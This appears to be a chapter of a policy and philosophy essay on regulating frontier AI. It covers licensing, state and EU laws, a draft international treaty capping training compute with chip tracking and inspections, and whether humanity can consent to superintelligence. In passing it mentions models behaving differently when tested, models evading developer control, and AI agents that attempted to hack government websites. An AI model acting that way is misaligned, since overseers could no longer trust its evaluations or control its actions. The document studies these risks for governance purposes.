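OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation that month. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), one of the blueprint's three parts would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. That would extend some states' existing disclosure rules to the whole country, but it would not by itself create a licensing requirement.

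Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. This problem is worse with AI than with aircraft. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and calculate how much stronger it is than it needs to be. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether people will lose control of a model, and a model, unlike a wing, may behave differently when it is being tested. An inspector could therefore license a dangerous model in good faith, or refuse a harmless one.

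The FAA's history also shows how a licensing authority can come to depend on the companies it licenses. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the rest in 2019. Private testers of AI could have a similar weakness if developers chose among them, since the most lenient would attract the most business. The FAA could ground the aircraft, and Amodei wants regulators to be able to reverse the release of an AI model too. That would work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

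Amodei's June proposal also departs from the aviation model. In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer needs a special certificate before it can fly even a prototype. The proposal would let the government block deployment, but gives it no clear power to keep a developer's staff from using an unreleased model for research, which is the use that matters most for self-improvement.

Suppose a company finishes a model in January, starts using it for AI research in February and applies for a licence in July. If each model takes three months to help build the next, the first successor is finished in May and has been working on another since then. Refusing the licence in July would keep the outdated model from customers, but the company could continue using the better one internally. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November is aimed at this gap, because it would restrict research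 use directly and an agency could lengthen it.

### What SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, and companies must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from that use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not treat automated AI research as a separate risk.

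SB 53 legally requires a company to keep the promises in its own framework. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying, though not from building, a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

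The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act's preamble mentions loss of control and models that train other models. Many developers follow an official code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they must always assess the risk of losing control, and should consider whether a model can automate AI research. They also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable.

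The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model in order to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market.

### Could anyone halt internal use?

None of the three laws clearly gives an authority the power to stop a developer from using a model internally before its release. The two state laws rely on disclosure and fines. The EU's powers are tied to its market, and the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches customers. If a company in California used a new model only to build its successor, the Commission could threaten to keep the eventual product out of Europe, which could be expensive for the company, but the research would already have happened.

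| Arrangement | Strongest outside power | Would it reach a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | To report, with redactions | Yes, while Anthropic allows it |
| White House accord | To advise the board committee | Yes, if the company keeps its promise |
| US review before release | To advise | Only if the company submits the model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | To see the company's reports and seek fines | Yes for reporting, but not to halt use |
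| EU AI Act | To forbid sale in the EU | Mostly not |
| Amodei's June proposal | To forbid release | Not clearly |
| Injunction that Florida requested | To forbid development | Yes, at one company |

The last row comes from a lawsuit. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Uthmeier thinks the company cannot properly regulate its own technology. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites. It also uses OpenAI's support for pacing against the company: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

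OpenAI had asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. An order against OpenAI alone could put it behind Anthropic and Google without slowing the field much. The judge, who would have no technical staff and no evaluator inside the company, would also have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail. Still, the request shows that a court willing to use its ordinary powers could forbid development without a law about AI, though the company would certainly appeal.

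The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed that people should have to approve every successor model.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

All these arrangements depend on people inside the company who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, ten days after Brockman signed the White House accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

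OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

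Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can have a real safety concern and still break a reasonable rule about secrets. AI companies hold information that would help thieves or competitors. But outsiders cannot judge whether these researchers went too far without knowing what they disclosed, and OpenAI considers that information sensitive. OpenAI itself investigated the case, decided it and announced the result.

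Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Suppose an engineer knows that staff have started using a new model for research before its safety tests are complete, but says nothing because they aren't sure whether this is confidential. The evaluator still has every formal right of access, but doesn't know which logs to open.

SB 53 protects safety staff who tell California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a serious danger. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A law requiring embedded evaluators could extend the protection to employees who report to them and specify what those employees may disclose. It could also let someone outside the company decide, before a dismissal takes effect, whether an employee disclosed more than the law allowed.

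## Prohibition by international agreement

A court or a national law can stop developers only where it has jurisdiction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Supporters of a prohibition therefore want one that covers the whole world.

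### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place until two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the second is "strong public buy-in".

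More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed by the day of the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

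The first condition requires scientists to agree that developers will build superintelligence safely, which is stricter than agreeing that someone could. Whether developers will do so depends on how carefully companies behave as well as on the science. The ban can be lifted only if both conditions hold, and even then the wording does not require anyone to lift it. The statement also leaves open who would judge whether the conditions hold, and public buy-in is hard to define.

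A permanent ban would have no conditions for lifting it. For example, countries that join the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons give up these weapons for good, however well the lasers work. If scientists found a reliable way to control superintelligence and nearly everyone wanted it built, governments could lift a conditional ban but would have to break or rewrite a permanent one. A conditional ban would also be permanent in practice if its conditions were impossible to meet. This would happen if "broad consensus" meant agreement from 95% of AI researchers and a tenth of them would never be convinced.

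Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that its aim differs from that of an ordinary ban, but it would still forbid developers to build superintelligence until they met the demand.

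### A ban on self-improvement alone

Other campaigners want to prohibit a method, recursive self-improvement, instead of a result. On 14 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote in an open letter that self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026). Türk urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe, according to Brakel's *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute (2026). Three civil society groups, AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, issued a similar statement ten days later. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, would forbid anyone to design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve".

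Each kind of ban would prohibit some work that the other allows. Human researchers who built superintelligence over fifteen years with little help from AI would violate the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence, but not a ban on self-improvement. An AI system that did nothing but repeatedly redesign a program that predicts protein shapes might violate a broad ban on self-improvement without bringing superintelligence any closer.

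One advantage of banning self-improvement is that companies are already doing it, whereas nobody has built superintelligence yet. A ban would also directly limit the speed of change. But somebody would have to decide which uses of AI count as self-improvement, and inspectors would have to find out what AI systems are working on, which is harder than measuring how much compute a training run uses.

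### What one draft treaty would prohibit

A ban on superintelligence is hard to put into practice because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce it, so a treaty has to stop developers earlier. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have since written a much more detailed draft. MIRI's staff believe that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their treaty.

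Their draft limits training as follows:

| Compute for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 on further training of a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

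The cap of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and below the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it released in late 2024. Frontier companies could keep serving customers with their existing models but could not train better ones. Either country's inspectors could refuse a medium-sized run, so a Chinese inspector could stop a project at an American university.

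The draft would also give countries 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and place it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy any.

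The limits on research are the most unusual part. Countries would have to prohibit work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for a particular purpose, such as finding drugs, as long as this did not advance general ability. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. The US government has claimed a similar power over nuclear weapons research since 1946, but the courts have never settled whether that power violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

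Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and inspect computers. But they argue that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, people would lose some freedom to research and publish long before the danger arrived.

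### Inspections and the response to violations

An Executive Council would run the system, with the US and China as its first members. It could act only if all members agreed. A country that suspected a secret project could ask the Council for a challenge inspection. The host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

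This procedure has a serious gap, because the US and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. The drafters took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. Scher and colleagues expect each country's spies, and whistleblowers who could claim asylum abroad, to make up for the gap.

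If the Council found a violation, it could require stricter monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members could also take these actions against a country that never joined. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

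Enforcing the treaty depends heavily on good intelligence. Suppose a country outside it builds a data centre with 10,000 H100s, says it is for weather forecasts and refuses to admit inspectors. Those chips could reach the cap in little more than a day, so other countries might think they had no time for sanctions. But the data centre might really be for weather forecasts. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for military action. They say precedents show that such measures are possible, not that they work. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons could also start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

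A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters, which it might refuse to do. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### What inspectors can see

Verification means ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. Under the draft treaty, it would involve four steps:

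1. Find the chips. Inspectors would compare owners' declarations with sales records. This is practical because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them. Satellites can spot large data centres by their size, heat and power lines.
2. Keep track of them. Each country would update its register every 90 days and announce any move of chips two weeks ahead. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.
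3. Check what they are doing. Training usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent large-scale training. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result.
4. Look for anything nobody declared, through challenge inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers.

The first step gets harder as clusters get smaller. The power figures below assume 700 watts per chip and leave out cooling and other equipment. The other figures come from Scher and colleagues.

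| Number of H100s | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When they would expect to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Second year |

The largest data centres are impossible to hide from a satellite, but 16 chips use only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. The draft gives countries 120 days to register everything, though the smallest clusters are expected to take until the second year. A secret cluster of 100 chips that started on the first day and was discovered on day 100 would be about 85% of the way to the cap. Smuggled chips are a particular worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000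 and a million H100s into China, and 100,000 is enough for a thousand clusters of 100.

Chips with built-in monitoring would make inspection easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop versions that can resist a government's attempts to cheat undetected. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or the chips would have to be switched off.

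Monitoring electricity use won't reveal a better algorithm, which may be only a few pages of code that one person can remember. The draft tries to address this by monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But a handful of researchers testing a completely different approach on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

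Inspectors would also struggle to see what a finished model is being used for. A data centre where AI agents answer customers' questions can have the same chips, cables and power use as one where agents look for better ways to train AI. To tell the two apart, someone would have to read what the agents write, but companies and their customers consider that private.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mainly controls training. When they wrote it, they thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough at research to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how models are used, by more intrusive means. That warning now applies, because a year later AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision. A treaty that only counted the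 compute used in training would not stop people from using existing models to find ways around it.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Like the compute thresholds in existing laws, the draft treaty's cap would weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate at which the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After n years, a legal run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that takes 3^n × 10^24 operations today. It would match a run of 10^26, a hundred times the cap, after

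log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, so in about four years developers could legally train models as capable as many of today's best.

The limit on unregistered chips weakens in the same way. To keep giving the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to five after a year and to one after two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to track individual chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

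| Fall in the compute needed each year | Time until a legal run matches 10^26 today | Time until one chip can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| To a sixth (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| To a third | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| By a sixth, if a research ban slowed progress that much | 25 years | 15 years |

The last row shows why the drafters reluctantly want to restrict research. The cap could hold for decades with the restriction but would last only a few years without it, which is less time than some treaties take to negotiate. Even if progress were slow on average, a sudden jump would still be possible. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the historical rate.

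The treaty's technical staff could lower the cap immediately if they saw a danger, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both approved it. The staff could also test models from medium-sized runs to see whether a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model. These tests would not reveal an algorithm that someone had kept secret.

### How the ban could end

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. They might have to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

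These conditions are suggestions, not terms of the treaty. Under the draft, the Executive Council can change any article if all its members agree. If the US and China were still its only members, they could lift the ban for everyone. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years but would have no vote on the matter. The suggested conditions also leave out the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

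The AI Futures Project has its own proposal for an international slowdown, called Plan A. Lifland would be willing to pursue either Plan A or the MIRI draft, which he calls Plan S. He wants a deal because the American lead over China is far shorter than the time he thinks safety research needs.

Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path in which the US and China first share information and set up secure lines of communication, and only later negotiate limits on training. Lifland wants an early pause before negotiations, partly to show China that the US is serious, since giving something up is more convincing than making a promise. But if China kept developing AI while the talks dragged on for six months, its companies could catch up. Lifland would turn to his fallback, Plan B, only if the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever happened. The US would then cautiously resume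 development and try to slow China down.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have not agreed to prohibit superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. They and others have issued several international declarations since 2025, but none is legally binding.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the United Nations in September 2025 (French Center for AI Safety [CeSIA], 2025). More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and so has the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The organisers give examples, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but do not insist on any particular red line. This made the call easier to sign but left governments to settle the red lines themselves, which is the hardest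 part of the negotiation.

The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that governments had still not reached an agreement with less than four months left before the year-end deadline. By early December there was no treaty, and a few weeks are not enough to negotiate one. A narrower agreement is possible later, since the US and China have already accepted the principle that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

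On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but no American or Chinese leader signed. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and they want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call countries together when AI reaches a capability threshold. The text does not give this institution the power to forbid a dangerous model.

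Events at the UN that week showed that even this institution is a long way off. According to Aguirre (2026), in another *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" on 22 September, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Their briefing created no obligations. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the US and China can each veto them.

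French President Emmanuel Macron's office published a further declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. In its first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common tests would help a future treaty, because countries cannot enforce a capability threshold if they measure capability differently. But the commitment does not address whether anyone may build these models.

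Scher and colleagues also recommend hotlines on AI between American and Chinese officials. If an AI system from one country began attacking computers in the other, officials could use a hotline to explain that the attack was an accident before anyone retaliated. A hotline would not require either government to stop training a model.

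## What it would mean for humanity to consent

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the US and China lift the ban on superintelligence for everyone, while the Statement on Superintelligence would require public buy-in first. Neither text settles who would have to agree, and in what way, for anyone to be entitled to put all of humanity through a singularity.

### Consent and authorisation

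Consent is a person's own informed and free agreement to something done to them. Philosophers have studied it most closely in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a patient consents to a particular act as it was described to him, so a man who agrees to a cancer examination has not agreed to an operation. His consent is valid only if he is capable of deciding, understands what the doctor has told him and chooses voluntarily. He can usually change his mind later, and the doctor must then stop.

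The philosopher A. John Simmons defined consenting in 1976 as giving someone else a special right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act, according to the notes *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*. A patient can consent to surgery on her own body, but not on her neighbour's. In the same way, neither one person nor a million people together can consent to the risks of superintelligence on a neighbour's behalf.

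The consent of humanity would therefore take a yes from each of about eight billion people, and each of them would hold a veto. Suppose that every person, independently of the others, had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refused would be

(1 − 10^−9)^(8 × 10^9) ≈ e^−8 ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000.

Authorisation is a decision by a body entitled to decide for a group, and it binds members who disagree. When a parliament sets a speed limit, the police may stop drivers who voted against the government. If everyone in the world voted and 60% favoured superintelligence, 3.2 billion people would have refused consent. The vote might still authorise the project, but only if the world's voters were entitled to decide for the minority.

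*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether a superintelligence could ever govern legitimately, draws on several accounts of the right to govern. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Daniel Viehoff argues that expert knowledge does not confer political authority. On any of these views, the staff of an AI company could understand the risks better than anyone else and still have no right to accept them for other people.

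A body with the right to make decisions can still exceed its powers. A parliament may authorise a motorway, but not the killing of a minority. So even a flawless world vote might not be able to authorise a serious risk to everyone's life.

### Using AI is neither

Acquiescence means going along with something without agreeing to it. People acquiesce in AI development when they use a chatbot, accept an employer's AI policy or don't protest. An AI company might cite its many customers as proof that the public has agreed.

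Actions can express consent. A patient who sees a nurse holding a needle and stretches out an arm has agreed to the injection without speaking. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, classes this as tacit consent, which is actual consent given through actions in a particular context. The gesture counts as consent because patient and nurse both know what it means, and because the patient could pull the arm away. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a job application has agreed to have the application improved, but no convention makes that request count as consent to superintelligence.

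People also cannot opt out of the risk from superintelligence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts, John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that merely being in a country showed a person's willing submission to its government. David Hume replied that this was like saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep had agreed to obey the captain, when his only alternative was to jump into the sea. Superintelligence doesn't leave people even that alternative, because someone who cancels every AI subscription is exposed to the same risk as before.

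Acquiescence isn't authorisation, because no institution has made a decision. It does show that people find today's products useful, and a government should take that into account. Customers also help pay for the next model, but people can fund something without agreeing to it, as taxpayers do when their country fights a war they oppose.

### The argument from imposed risk

The main argument for waiting has three premises and a conclusion:

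1. A transition to superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently change everyone's life.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk without the agreement of the people exposed to it, or of a body entitled to act for them.
3. No such agreement exists.
4. Therefore, nobody may now go ahead.

Almost any activity could kill somebody, so the first premise needs a probability high enough to matter. Scher and colleagues report that many experts think AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Others think the chance is far lower. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

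In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) reports that the limits most often proposed for a risk of death too small to matter are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. If the experts' 10% is a hundred times too high, the risk is still 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the more lenient limit. To dismiss the danger as too small to matter, a sceptic would have to be more than 99.999% sure that AI will not kill everyone.

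The second premise is harder to defend. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) notes that many philosophers believe in a right not to be put at risk, but run into well-known puzzles when they try to say exactly what it involves. The right cannot be absolute. If it were, Hansson points out, you could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. If everyone used such vetoes, the result would be "a society of stalemates". Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, agrees that an unqualified right would drastically restrict people's freedom, but insists that a rights-based ethics cannot treat risks to others as unimportant.

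Hansson considers several rules and concludes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A rule that accepted any risk whose total benefits exceeded its total harm would let a factory poison its neighbours as long as the rest of the country gained enough. A rule that required every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would prohibit driving, because a stranger's car journey is of no use to the pedestrians it endangers. Hansson therefore looks at the whole system, in which people exchange risks. Drivers endanger one another, for example, and someone who lives near a factory may use goods made near other people's homes. The requirement that the system be fair rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and another gets nearly all the benefits.

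This rule does not require anyone's consent, so it is a real alternative to the second premise. Air travel satisfies both. An aircraft can crash into the home of someone who has never flown or agreed to the risk. But that person probably benefits from living in a society with air travel, legislatures have authorised air travel, and regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Almost everyone would survive even the worst crash and could change the rules afterwards.

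Industrial growth is a more difficult case. Nobody asked for humanity's consent before factories began to burn coal. Their emissions have changed the climate for everyone, and many of the countries that gained least from industry suffer most from that change. Under the second premise, the Industrial Revolution went ahead without the permission it needed. This conclusion is awkward because industry also lifted billions of people out of poverty.

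A defender of the premise can point out that early manufacturers did not know they were changing the climate, whereas AI companies publish warnings about their own technology. The damage also built up slowly enough for governments to pass clean-air laws and negotiate climate treaties, even if they acted late. These are good answers, but they narrow the premise to people who *knowingly* impose on everyone a risk that nobody could correct afterwards.

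Nuclear weapons are an objection even to this narrower version, because a few states keep arsenals that endanger everyone and never asked the rest of the world. This shows that states can impose such a risk without agreement, but not that they are entitled to. Many of the people exposed have objected, and in 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

The third premise is the most secure. No international body has authorised a transition to superintelligence. The US Congress has not authorised one for Americans merely by leaving AI development legal, because it has not considered the question, even though inventors in a free country do not normally need permission. Even if Congress passed an Act authorising the transition, it would not represent people in Kenya, who would face the same risk.

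An AI company could accept all three premises and still ask which of its actions the conclusion rules out. Each model is only somewhat better than the last, so no single release is the transition. The most reasonable answer is that it rules out steps that would start or contribute to a process nobody could stop. Capability thresholds are an attempt to identify those steps in advance. A hospital could still use AI to read scans.

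The argument also leaves open what governments should do. Even if it is wrong for a company to proceed, a badly designed ban could make matters worse. Opponents add that nobody has agreed to a delay either, and that people whom AI might have saved could die because of it.

### Who is affected?

If consent is impossible, the next best thing may be to give everyone affected a say. This idea, the all-affected principle, goes back to a Roman legal maxim, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain, while others get worse storms. Countries that have no lawful way to influence the project send spies, and one sends soldiers. Like the billionaire, an AI company operates under one country's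 laws but could affect people everywhere.

Philosophers disagree about who should be included in a vote. Another vote cannot settle this, because somebody must first decide who may take part in it, a difficulty known as the boundary problem. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is actually affected also depends on what the voters decide. In a vote on whether to build superintelligence, a farmer in Bolivia would carry on much as before if the proposal failed, but her life would change completely if it passed. If only people who are actually affected may vote, the organisers would have to know the result before they could draw up the list of voters.

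Goodin would give a say in a decision to everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. He accepts that this would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere", and that it cannot be done. David Owen, in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012), defends the version of this all-affected principle that includes only those actually affected. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, rejects both the all-affected principle and its main rival, which gives a say to everyone subject to a decision.

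This dispute matters less than usual for superintelligence. If the first premise of the argument from imposed risk is true, everyone alive is possibly affected, and if the transition happens, everyone is actually affected. In a later chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin explains why letting Americans decide about American companies isn't enough. Countries have separate electorates partly because people used to affect their neighbours far more than anyone else. Distance was never morally important in itself, and it is now a poor guide to who affects whom.

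Even with everyone included, somebody has to choose the options. A ballot that asks whether to build superintelligence in 2028 or 2030 gives all adults a vote but leaves out the most important option, which is not to build it. People also have different amounts at stake. Fung and Gray discuss giving people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, but it is unclear how that would work here, such as how to weigh a healthy twenty-year-old, who has the most years to lose, against a dying patient, who may have the most to gain. Equal votes avoid this calculation but ignore the differences in what people have at stake.

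Goodin thinks a vote for everyone is impossible, so he proposes instead that international law compensate people for the effects of decisions they had no part in. Compensation could help someone who loses a job to AI, but it could not help if humanity went extinct, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

In *Defining the demos*, Ben Saunders proposes limiting what any electorate may do, rather than enlarging the electorate, just as a person's freedom does not include a right to injure others. American voters could then not authorise a grave risk to Kenyans, however large their majority, and no world election would be needed. But somebody would still have to decide which risks count as injuries, and if no body could grant exceptions, the limit would be a permanent prohibition.

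### Would any reasonable person agree?

A developer could argue that nobody needs to ask for humanity's consent, because any reasonable person would accept superintelligence in return for an end to disease and poverty. This argument appeals to hypothetical consent. In such theories, as Stark describes them, a rule is justified if idealised people in idealised circumstances would have agreed to it.

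The standard objection, from Ronald Dworkin, is that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a stranger takes your bicycle, leaves twice its value in cash and says you would have accepted that price. The stranger may be right, but still hasn't bought the bicycle. If the deal was good for you, that is a reason in its favour, but your imaginary agreement isn't a further reason.

Stark thinks this objection fails against theories that use hypothetical consent to justify moral principles. Most moral duties, such as the duty not to harm people needlessly, do not depend on anyone's actual consent. She may well be right, in which case hypothetical consent could help philosophers work out which risks are acceptable in general. But a developer needs permission to do something to particular people, and their actual consent matters for that.

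Idealised people might not agree with one another anyway. Hansson notes that philosophers have found no single rule for decisions under risk that everyone in such a thought experiment would follow. Suppose you expect to live another 40 years, and a transition offers you a 90% chance of 80 years and a 10% chance of immediate death. On average, you would get

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72 years.

Someone who goes by the average accepts, and someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome refuses. Both can be perfectly reasonable.

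The average is also a less reliable guide here than in ordinary safety policy. In Hansson's example, compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300. Because there are many separate accidents, chance largely evens out, and the law will save about 100 people a year. But humanity would go through a transition to superintelligence only once, and if it ended in extinction, no later successes could make up for it.

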